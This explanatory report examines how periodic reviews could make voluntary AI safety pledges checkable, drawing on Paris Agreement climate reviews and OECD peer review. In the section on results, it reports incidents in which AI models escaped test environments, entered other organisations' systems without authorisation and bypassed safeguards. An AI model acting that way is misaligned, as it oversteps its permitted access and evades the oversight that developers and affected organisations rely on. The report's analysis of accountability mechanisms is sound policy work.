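# Designing periodic reviews that make voluntary AI safety pledges checkable

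## What a stocktake is and which AI pledges there are to check

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they learn and, in some cases, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Governments brokered most of these promises, but no law required them, and the companies have mostly reported on their own progress. A stocktake is a review, repeated on a fixed timetable, of how far companies or governments have kept such promises.

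One pledge concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In July 2023 seven companies pledged to give access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it for their jobs, to store the weights securely and to run a "robust insider threat detection program", in the words of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Nine more companies signed up later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the commitments had been kept. For 11 of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple, they found no document sufficient to show that the company had kept any part of the weight pledge.

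This does not mean that the 11 broke it. They never promised to publish evidence that they kept it, as the researchers acknowledge, and a firm may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it catches spies among its own staff. A company that guards its weights closely and one that does nothing could leave the same public record. The pledge may not even have applied to all 11. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Strictly, the pledge did not require a signatory that never built such a model to guard any weights. From the public record of the time, no outsider could show whether these companies had kept the pledge.

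A pledge here is a public promise by a company or government that no law obliges it to make or keep. Most pledges contain several promises, so a reviewer splits them into indicators, each a narrow question to answer from evidence. Wang and colleagues drew three from the pledge to secure model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs an insider threat programme, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

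A useful indicator needs a checkable claim behind it (some writers prefer "falsifiable"), meaning one can say in advance what evidence would show the claim to be false. "Only the forty people on this list can open the weights" is checkable, because an access log showing that anyone else had opened them would refute it. It is hard to think of any log that would count against "We take weight security very seriously", so that claim is not checkable.

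Wang and colleagues scored each indicator 1 or 0, and a 0 could mean either that a document fell short or that there was no document. For a stocktake, it seems better to use three marks: met, not met, and not shown. "Not shown" means that evidence was missing, not that a breach was proven. The 11 companies would get "not shown" on the weight pledge.

Reviews also differ in who does the checking. In peer review, members of a group review one another, as governments do at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies. In an external audit, an outside body does the review and has access to non-public evidence. Wang and colleagues could not see such evidence, whereas an external auditor could have asked for the access logs.

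### The main pledges since 2023

Four sets of company pledges matter most for a reviewer.

| Pledge | Date | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | No fixed list; any organisation may endorse it | Eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI |
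| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, others later | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, and hold back models that stay above them |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee |

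The companies meant the 2023 White House commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI is no longer in force, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked the commitments.

The Hiroshima code is the hardest of the four to review because it is unclear whom to review. The G7 issued it on 30 October 2023 as "voluntary guidance", and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it the same way. Some developers publicly endorsed the code, as the start-up Inflection did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, but it has no signature page. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools with the OECD and others.

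The Seoul commitments are the most detailed. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit on 21 May 2024, and more companies had signed by February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, according to the copy in a policy archive, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what it will do when it finds them. In it, the company sets thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. If it cannot bring the risk below them, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

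The signatories also left themselves room to change course. Given the state of the science, their approaches "may evolve in the future", and when that happens "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company that rewrites its framework has therefore kept to the text only if it publicly explains why. So a stocktake of the Seoul commitments has to compare successive versions of each framework and look for the stated reasons.

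The clause covers the approaches in paragraphs I to VIII, and the promise to hold back a dangerous model is in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company could loosen even that promise and stay within the commitments, so long as it gave its reasons. On a stricter reading, only the methods may change, and the stated outcomes, such as effective management of risk, stay fixed. The text does not settle which reading is right, so a review body would have to choose one and announce it before the first round.

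Paragraph VII also exempts companies from publishing details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. A reviewer with a government mandate might therefore have a claim to these details that a university team lacks.

President Trump described the 2026 accord as morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it created no new regulatory requirements. In December the six companies agreed on dates for several of its steps, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

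### The links a stocktake needs

To get from a promise to a judgement that outsiders can rely on, a stocktake needs a chain of six links:

1. A worded pledge, in public, exact enough to yield indicators.
2. A report in which the company states what it did about each part of the pledge.
3. Evidence behind the report, such as test results, logs or dated approvals.
4. A reviewer other than the company itself.
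5. A published finding, with a mark and the reasons for it.
6. Follow-up, meaning a deadline for putting things right, a re-check and some consequence.

A review body is the organisation that runs the stocktake, appoints the reviewers and publishes the findings. If one of the six links fails, good work on the other five does little to make up for it, and recent AI pledges include examples of nearly every way a link can fail.

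In August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that had gone over it with officials. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules." A group of advocates made the same complaint to the president in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot write indicators for the framework without seeing its wording.

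Later that September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group's argument was partly legal, which shows that a pledge can become a duty if a state passes a law holding companies to policies they wrote for themselves.

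The pledge on model weights lacked public evidence, and the 2023 commitments as a whole had no reviewer. Some called for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported when the companies signed that there was no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The best example of a missing finding comes from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where four leading developers agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about this for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, a spokesperson replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves" and did not address the access question. The British government was best placed to know whether the companies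 had given access, but the public got a press report instead of a finding, and no company had to answer for it.

Follow-up is the part that pledges most often leave out altogether. The Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a framework but no consequence for missing it. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something that METR did not count as a full framework for severe risks.

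### Documents, procedures and results

METR could draw up that list from public web pages because it deals with the easiest kind of claim to check, that a company has a document. Other pledges are claims that a company follows a procedure or achieves a result. In the Seoul text, signatories pledge to publish a framework (a document), assess a model's risks before deploying it (a procedure), and keep those risks below their thresholds (a result).

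When a company has published nothing, the right mark depends on what it promised. If it promised to publish a framework by a deadline that has passed, the reviewer can write "not met". If it promised to run a risk assessment, the right mark is "not shown", because the assessment may exist internally. An external auditor can usually resolve this by asking for the dated assessment and checking it against the release date, although an assessment done on time may still be done badly.

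Results are much harder to check, and harder in AI than in most fields. A government that promises to cut emissions can count tonnes of gas, but a company that promises to keep severe risk below a threshold is making a claim about the probability of an event that may never happen. Suppose one model has a one in a hundred chance of contributing to a disaster in a given year, and another has a one in ten thousand chance. Either would very likely go a year without contributing to one, so a reviewer who sees a year without a disaster learns almost nothing about which model the company released.

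Tests before release only partly fill the gap. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm. A successful attack shows that the danger exists, but a failed one doesn't show that the model is safe, because the testers may have missed an approach that works. The 2023 White House text describes such evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Companies also largely choose their own thresholds, so two developers could both keep their promise while accepting quite different levels of risk.

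Events in 2026 showed that companies can follow the procedures they promised and still get bad results. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own in testing, according to Mascellino. These incidents happened during the evaluations the companies had promised to run. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reported that by late September the two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards or taken unauthorised actions. If the developers need a review on that scale to establish what their own models did, an outside reviewer is in a worse position. Raw incident counts would not help much, since a company that looks harder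 will find more.

In practice, reviewers will more often be able to mark a result "not met", after a serious incident, than "met". They may then come to rely on documents, which are easier to mark clearly, and end up giving high scores to companies that write well.

### Flexibility or the appearance of action

People who favour voluntary pledges point first to speed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time to pass, and that in the meantime the commitments gave "some measure of accountability" and a possible basis for later government action. Pledges are also more flexible than law. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 commitments, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal, pursue aims other than minimising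 legal risk, and take one approach across countries with different legal systems. In Seoul, for example, companies from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the same text, which no national parliament could have required of them all.

The case against voluntary pledges, as Wang and colleagues put it, is that signing may give "the illusion" of significant action. Companies face no penalty for falling short, they write, so they may sign and then do nothing, do only part of what they pledged, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports that a third-party review in July 2026 found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. If "quietly" is accurate, any Seoul signatories among them may have breached the clause on public reasons.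 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned about AI risk, took a position between the two camps in 2024, welcoming the Seoul commitments and saying that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

The argument for speed has weakened, at least in the United States. The White House presented its 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later it asked for voluntary promises again. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

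Much of this dispute is about whether companies behaved differently because they had signed. A company that promised only what it already did can keep its pledge in full without changing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did for each part of it, so that readers can tell new work from old. That would only work if someone also recorded what each company was doing when it signed, and it is probably too late to reconstruct this with much confidence for the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

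## How the Paris Agreement reviews national climate pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty does not require countries to meet their targets, but it does require most of them to report on their progress every two years. Reviewers and other governments then examine the reports.

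The governments agreed the detailed rules in December 2018, in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). UNFCCC refers to both the UN climate convention, the parent treaty, and the secretariat that runs the process. The process has five steps.

| Step | How often | Who does it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pledge | Every five years | The country | One country |
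| Transparency report | Every two years | The country | One country |
| Technical expert review | After each report | Experts from a UN roster | One country |
| Public questioning | After each expert review | Other governments | One country |
| Global stocktake | Every five years | All governments, with the secretariat | All countries together |

Only the earlier steps review individual countries, so the global stocktake does not determine whether any particular country has kept its pledge.

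### The pledge and the report

Countries write their pledges in whatever terms suit them. One may cap its total emissions, another may promise lower emissions per unit of economic output, and a third may promise a cut relative to what it would otherwise have emitted. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) pointed out in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* that this makes it hard to know whether similar countries are offering similar sacrifices.

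The biennial transparency report partly standardizes what countries disclose. Every country counts its emissions using the guidelines of the UN's climate science panel and enters the results in common tables. It also reports progress on its pledge, using indicators it picks itself. Rich countries also report the climate aid they have given.

A country that doesn't enter a number in a cell of the emissions tables must enter a code instead. "NO" means that the activity does not occur in the country, "NE" that nobody estimated the figure, "IE" that the figure is included elsewhere, and "C" that it is confidential. The codes spare reviewers a lot of guessing. Wang and colleagues used no such codes with their 0 for AI companies.

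### What expert reviewers may conclude

The secretariat picks a review team from a roster of experts, most of them nominated by governments. The experts serve as individuals and must first complete a training course. One lead reviewer comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

Reviewers should send their first questions at least four weeks before the review week. After that week, they have two months to send the country a draft report, the country has a month to comment, and the reviewers have another month to finish. The review should take no more than 12 months, and the secretariat publishes the final report. Reviewers can use information that a country marks as confidential, but they cannot release it.

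The team checks whether the report follows the reporting rules. It considers how far the country has carried out and achieved its pledge and, where relevant, the support it gave other countries. It also lists areas where the country could improve its reporting, and helps developing countries that need it to identify where they lack capacity.

Under the UNFCCC rules, reviewers may not make political judgements. They may not review "the adequacy or appropriateness" of a pledge or of the indicators chosen to track it. They also may not review whether a country's domestic policies or its aid to other countries are adequate. A review team can tell a country that one of its tables is missing, but not that its target is too weak or that it ought to close its coal plants.

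Reviewers also work under tight limits when they consider whether a country is keeping its pledge:

- Where a country's indicators point in different directions, UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) tells reviewers to report on each one separately.
- If a country reaches its target early, the team can note this, but the final judgement has to wait for the end year because emissions may rise again.
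- Some targets depend on conditions, such as foreign money. The lead reviewers agreed in May 2026 that teams should not judge whether such conditions were met, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). The country assesses that itself, and if it reports that they were not fully met, the team normally leaves the target alone.
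- Teams may not use a country's projections to assess its progress, unless the country chose a projection as the baseline for its target. A government's own forecast that it will miss its target is thus no basis for a finding.

Reviewers issue a "recommendation" when a country breaks a mandatory reporting rule and an "encouragement" when it leaves out something optional. A compliance committee can also consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules. In May 2026, almost a year and a half after the first reports were due, the lead reviewers were still helping the committee work out what that phrase should mean.

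### Review formats and flexibility

Reviews come in four formats. In an in-country review, the team visits with the government's consent. In a centralised review, the team meets in one place and may cover several countries. In a desk review, the members work from home. In a simplified review, used in years when no full report is due, the secretariat checks only the emissions inventory. A country should have an in-country review for its first report and at least twice in ten years, including for the report on whether it achieved its pledge.

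Developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralised review instead, and can also report less. For example, their emissions inventory may end three years before the report instead of two. Some items that are mandatory for other countries, such as projections, are optional for them. The least developed countries and small island states may decide whether to submit the information at all.

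Each developing country decides whether it needs the flexibility. It has to name the rule concerned, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers may check that it has done so, but not whether the claim is justified. Of the 66 developing countries covered by UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), 47 used at least one flexibility provision. Some plainly needed to, such as Guinea-Bissau, which reported on only three greenhouse gases because it had no data for more, and called this temporary. But outsiders would struggle to distinguish such a country from one that could report fully and preferred not to.

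### Public questioning and the global stocktake

After the expert review, other governments can question the country. They can submit written questions online starting three months before a meeting. The country should try to answer a month before the meeting, though it may reply that a question is out of scope. It then gives a presentation and takes further questions in a session that observers can attend and anyone can watch online. The secretariat publishes the questions, answers and recording. If a country has not reported within 12 months of the deadline, the secretariat arranges for it to take part in this questioning anyway.

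The public sessions began in 2025. In October 2026, Trigg Talley and colleagues at the University of Maryland assessed the first round in the Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*. They called it a solid start, with constructive expert reviews. In their view, the main shortfall was that governments and civil society paid far less attention to the public sessions than the designers had envisioned. That attention matters because the system has few other sources of pressure.

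The global stocktake has had one round, in 2023. It runs from collecting information through a technical assessment to a discussion among governments. Berliner, Higham and Setzer (2023) describe the result of the technical assessment as a 46-page synthesis drawing on more than 1,600 documents. According to the synthesis, global emissions were not in line with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. So the system assesses adequacy, but only for the world as a whole. Since nobody officially divides the shortfall among countries, each government can agree that the total effort is too small and still think that others should fill the gap.

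### The record so far

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and by 15 April 2025 the secretariat had 101 to synthesise. By 31 July 2026 countries had submitted 134 reports, reviewers had conducted 86 expert reviews, and 49 countries had gone through public questioning, according to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts* (2026). As of 17 November the totals were 140 reports, 112 reviews and 80 countries questioned, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments did not adopt at that year's climate conference, COP31 in Antalya.

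This is a respectable turnout from just under 200 members, given that the system has no fines. The process is also running late. Second reports are due on 31 December 2026, but in mid-November at least 60 of the countries that had submitted a first report had not yet faced questions about it.

Much of the delay comes from the amount of work involved. In June 2026 the secretariat collected countries' complaints in *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC, 2026). More than twenty countries reported relying heavily on international consultants, particularly for emissions inventories and projections. More than twenty also depended on a few trained people at home, so a ministry could lose its expertise if some of them resigned. Some countries had underestimated how long the tables would take to fill in. A group of countries complained that the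 reporting tools suit large emitters and create needless work for small islands.

Countries often receive funding one project at a time, through a slow application process, which makes it hard to keep staff between reports. At an African workshop in April 2026, some countries were still waiting for funds to start their second report, while others had begun it before reviewers had finished with the first. Reviews are short of resources too. The lead reviewers asked governments to pay for their own experts to take part and to release them from their normal duties. They also welcomed a cheaper approach the secretariat had just tried in Kigali, where one team reviewed a group of least developed countries together.

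More than twenty countries told the secretariat that the work had strengthened their climate governance, for example by improving coordination between institutions. South Africa's representative said the written questions had helped the country coordinate its institutions and prepare for the live session.

### What happened when the United States left

President Trump announced the US withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. It took effect on 27 January 2026, and a separate exit from the UN climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Because the review rules apply only to members of the Agreement, the United States owes no second report under it, and other governments cannot call its officials to a session reviewing one.

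After the US left the agreement, more countries reported, and reviews and question sessions continued, but the exit damaged what the pledges were expected to achieve. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reported that the UN's annual Emissions Gap Report put expected warming this century at 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, 0.3 °C higher than a year earlier. The UN report said the US "abandonment" of its pledge had raised the odds of greater warming. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, Nevitt (2026) expected people to judge the Antalya conference mainly by who took the US's place.

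The UN could still single out the United States as the major exception to a slowdown in emissions among the G20 economies in 2025. Analysts can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and similar statistics, even if its government doesn't cooperate. An AI company that withdrew from a stocktake would be much harder to monitor, because most of the evidence about its testing and security is in its own files. A designer might therefore ask companies to agree, when they join, that reviewers may finish and publish any review already under way.

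### Does pledge and review change behaviour?

None of this shows that the process cuts emissions. *Is Enhanced Transparency the "Backbone" of the Paris Agreement?* (van Deursen and Gupta) treats it as an assumption that mandatory reporting and review can make up for gaps left by voluntary targets. The secretariat's synthesis found that 50 countries, with 58.6 per cent of global emissions, had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets, but they might have done so anyway. Simon Stiell, the head of the secretariat, goes further in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), crediting UN climate cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4 °C to around 2.6 °C. But as Barrett and Dannenberg noted in 2016, nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Agreement. Renewable energy has also become much cheaper, and it is hard to say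 how much of that is due to the treaty.

Barrett and Dannenberg instead built a small version of the problem in a laboratory, with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in 39 groups of five. Each student held 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep each chip or put it into a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each group member. If the pot ended with 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, each chip cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, down to zero at 100.

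Past the 50 mark, giving an expensive chip cost its owner €1 and returned about €0.45 to the owner, but €2.25 to the group. Each student was therefore better off keeping the chips, even though everyone would have been better off if all the students gave everything.

Each group first set a target, the median of its members' proposals. Each student then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

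In all four versions, the average target was higher than the average pledge, and the average pledge was higher than the average contribution. Sorting the groups by how much they gave shows the gap:

| Chips the group gave, out of 100 | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 |

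The six worst groups pledged nearly 75 chips on average and gave 50 at most, which made the loss certain. On average, 1.66 of their members gave five chips or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the best groups. The other members tended to cut their contributions once they saw these low contributions.

Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. It worked best when it came at the end, where contributions were 19 per cent higher than without grading and the average risk of the loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent. That improvement would be valuable if real, but the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). With only nine or ten groups for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect or produced this one by chance.

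The students also graded themselves more generously than their peers did. When the grading came last, they gave themselves 2.4 and their peers gave them 3.6, where lower grades are better. This is some reason to give self-assessment less weight in any stocktake.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 371 participants in Singapore, in groups of three, chose how much to produce. Higher production raised everyone's risk of losing the round's earnings. Some groups could make pledges, some of those also had fines for exceeding them, and in some groups members ranked one another for reputation. Average production was between 23.2 and 24.0 units in all six versions, above the 19.2 that would have been best for the group.

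Those who joined an agreement kept their pledges at least 90 per cent of the time, and fines raised that rate. But in every version, at most a third of the pledges were to produce less than the participant had before. Students in Magdeburg promised a lot and gave less than they promised. The Singapore groups promised little and delivered it, so a reviewer who checked only whether pledges were kept would have rated them highly.

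Del Ponte and colleagues note that sanctions raise contributions in other experiments when they are large enough to make free-riding unprofitable. Participants in their own study could avoid the fines by staying out of the agreement or pledging little, and an AI company could do the same under a voluntary scheme.

Students in a one-off game are a rough stand-in for governments, which face voters, journalists and the next round of review. Berliner and colleagues argue that repeated reviews can have indirect effects even when compliance is poor. They draw on the Open Government Partnership, where an independent body assesses the reform commitments that members make in two-year cycles. Many of those commitments failed, but the regular deadlines gave reformers inside and outside government dates to plan their work around. A similar effect seems plausible in AI companies, where a safety team might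 use an approaching review to get a budget approved. But the evidence comes from case studies of governments, and the effect is probably slow.

### What to copy and what to change

The common tables and the codes that explain each gap are most worth copying, because they let readers compare reports directly. Publishing every review is just as worthwhile, with the reviewed party allowed to comment on the draft but not to block it. Calling in members that have not reported is also a good practice, since the easiest way to avoid awkward questions would otherwise be to send nothing.

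The Paris Agreement's ban on reviewers judging whether a pledge is adequate is a poor model for AI. Governments probably would not have accepted outside review without it, and AI companies might make the same demand. But under such a ban, a reviewer could confirm that a company stayed below its own risk threshold but could not say that the threshold was far too lax. A workable compromise may be to report separately on whether the company kept its pledge and how demanding the pledge was. Neither finding requires ranking companies, and the Paris system operates without the ratings and lists that the Financial Action Task Force uses.

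Reviews of AI pledges should also be faster. The first Paris reports contained data only up to 2022, and some countries will face questions about them in 2027. AI developers replace their leading models several times in such a period, so a finding that took that long would concern a model no longer in use. The simplified review is a better example to follow. The secretariat has six weeks to draft its check of an emissions inventory, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat publishes the result within another four. On that timetable, a review body could report a missing safety framework or risk assessment within 14 weeks of the deadline and leave the harder questions for a fuller review.

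## How OECD peer review works

In OECD peer review, governments examine each other, whereas under the Paris Agreement individual experts write the reviews and other governments ask questions afterwards. According to Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study of the OECD's practice, the aim is to help the state under review improve its policies, adopt good practices and comply with agreed standards.

OECD peer reviews cover subjects from economic policy to bribery, but they follow broadly the same steps. Members agree on a standard. The country under review answers a questionnaire, and experts from a few other member countries visit it with staff of the secretariat, the OECD's permanent administration. The secretariat drafts a report, the members debate it, and the OECD publishes it. Later, the country reports on how it has acted on the report's recommendations.

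Every member is reviewed in turn. According to the OECD, this keeps any country from feeling singled out, and a government can use the recommendations to win support at home for difficult measures.

### The Working Group on Bribery

The OECD's most demanding reviews are probably those on bribery. Its Anti-Bribery Convention, signed in 1997, legally obliges its 46 current parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Ignoring such bribes helps a country's exporters win contracts, so each government is tempted to look away and wants to be sure that the others do not. The parties review one another through the Working Group on Bribery, and none can opt out.

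Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, describes four phases, each more demanding than the one before.

| Phase | Main question | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the country's laws adequate? | None |
| 2 | Does the country apply them? | About a week |
| 3 | Does it investigate and punish foreign bribery? | Yes, in a shorter review than phase 2 |
| 4 (since 2016) | Does it enforce the law, and has it fixed earlier weaknesses? | Two to four days |

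A country that does badly may have to repeat a phase, sometimes twice, before it moves on. Phased reviews would also suit AI pledges. A first round could check whether each company's safety framework covers what the company promised, and a later round could check whether its staff followed the framework.

The OECD's guide to phase 4 (2023) sets out the current procedure. Two countries act as lead examiners and normally send two experts each, preferably including a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. Where possible, one of the two countries has a legal system similar to that of the country under review, and one took part in its previous review. Every party examines two others over a cycle of five to seven years and pays its own experts' travel costs.

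During the visit, the government must make available every official the team asks to meet. The team also hears from companies and civil society. Government officials may sit in on those sessions but should not intervene. Their presence could still make some witnesses cautious. A country does not have to disclose information that its own laws protect, but if it withholds such information, it discusses alternatives with the team, such as giving the information only orally.

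The secretariat drafts the report with the examiners' preliminary views, and the country under review comments on the draft. The full group then goes through the text in three readings, with separate meetings in between to settle disputes. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the secretariat, the draft must include the disagreement so that the group can decide.

The group adopts the report by "consensus minus one", meaning that the country under review can insist that the report reflect its views but can't stop the group from adopting or publishing it. The country must also publish the main findings in a national language within two months.

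Within two years, the country reports in writing on every recommendation and explains any that it has not acted on. The group marks each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. The OECD publishes the country's account with the group's conclusions as a cover note.

If a country persistently fails to act, the group can use various measures, in any order:

- It can require a progress report at each of its meetings, which take place four times a year.
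- It can ask for an action plan. In December 2025, for example, it gave Colombia a year to produce one for five high-priority recommendations, according to the OECD's *Colombia needs to urgently address serious deficiencies in its foreign bribery framework* (2025). The group was concerned that Colombia had "progressively disengaged" from its obligations.
- It can write to the responsible minister or send a high-level mission to meet ministers.
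- It can put neglected recommendations on a public list, or publicly suspend the country's move to the next phase.
- It can issue a due diligence warning, a public statement that banks and business partners may have reason to look more closely at companies from that country. The country first gets a confidential warning.

None of these is a fine. The due diligence warning probably comes closest, because it can cost a country's companies time and business.

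### The warning against Türkiye

Türkiye joined the Convention in 2000 and received a due diligence warning on 9 July 2026. Boguslawski (2026), in *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings*, called the warning an uncommon step that followed almost two decades of criticism.

The group had tried milder measures first. Modern Diplomacy's *Turkey's foreign bribery enforcement framework needs to be urgently strengthened* (2019) reports that in March 2019 the group announced it would send a high-level mission to Ankara in 2020 unless Türkiye took concrete action by October. One complaint was that Turkish law did not clearly make state-owned companies liable for bribery. In November 2022 the group publicly expressed its frustration in the OECD's *Türkiye should immediately address long-standing key recommendations to fight foreign bribery* (2022). Türkiye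 had told the group three times that it was preparing measures on state-owned companies and whistleblower protection, but had taken no concrete steps on either.

By the time the group adopted its phase 4 report on 13 June 2024, Türkiye had made state-owned companies liable and substantially raised corporate fines. But it still had no whistleblower law, 17 years after the group first recommended one, and had never held any person or company liable for bribing a foreign official (OECD, *Türkiye's foreign bribery enforcement remains poor and needs urgent overhaul*, 2024). The group's pressure may have helped bring about the change on state-owned companies, but that change took years.

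Türkiye's two-year follow-up was due in June 2026. By then it had fully implemented 10 of the 71 recommendations, partially implemented 12, and not implemented the other 49, according to the Middle East Forum's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey's Lack of Foreign Bribery Enforcement*. Its author, Abdullah Bozkurt, is a harsh critic of the Turkish government, but Samanyolu Haber's *OECD raporu* (2026) gives the same counts, citing a column in another Turkish outlet. Türkiye had never investigated 15 of the 23 bribery allegations known at the time of the phase 4 report.

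Türkiye also declined to update the group on its enforcement, saying that it would do so once it had designated a special prosecution unit. The group called this "unacceptable" and concluded that Türkiye had taken no steps to investigate. A company could likewise refuse to answer questions in an AI stocktake. "Not shown" would still be the right mark, but the report should state that the company refused, so that readers can distinguish it from a company that nobody asked.

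The OECD (2026) said that the warning would stay in force until Türkiye had effectively addressed the issues behind it, and that the group does not base such decisions on a ranking of countries. Implementation has also been low in Spain, which had fully implemented only 15 of its 70 recommendations and left 34 undone, according to the National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

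### Reviews without a legal standard

The Working Group can be blunt with Türkiye because the Convention is law, and reviewers can check whether a country has a statute that makes its companies liable for bribery abroad. The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), part of its annual report on development aid, explains that reviewers may measure a country against binding legal principles or against policies that governments have agreed internationally. The OECD's reviews of aid donors use softer standards, mostly agreed policies and targets.

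The standard is looser still in the OECD's economic reviews. Reviewers may think that a country's tax system holds back growth, and its finance ministry may disagree without breaking any rule. *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, an Australian Treasury paper, notes that a country's own officials will nearly always know its circumstances better than the reviewers do. The committee in charge adopts its reports by consensus, and the reviewed country sits on it, so that country's officials can hold out for wording they can accept. These reviews work by persuasion, and escalating against a country that had merely declined advice would make little sense.

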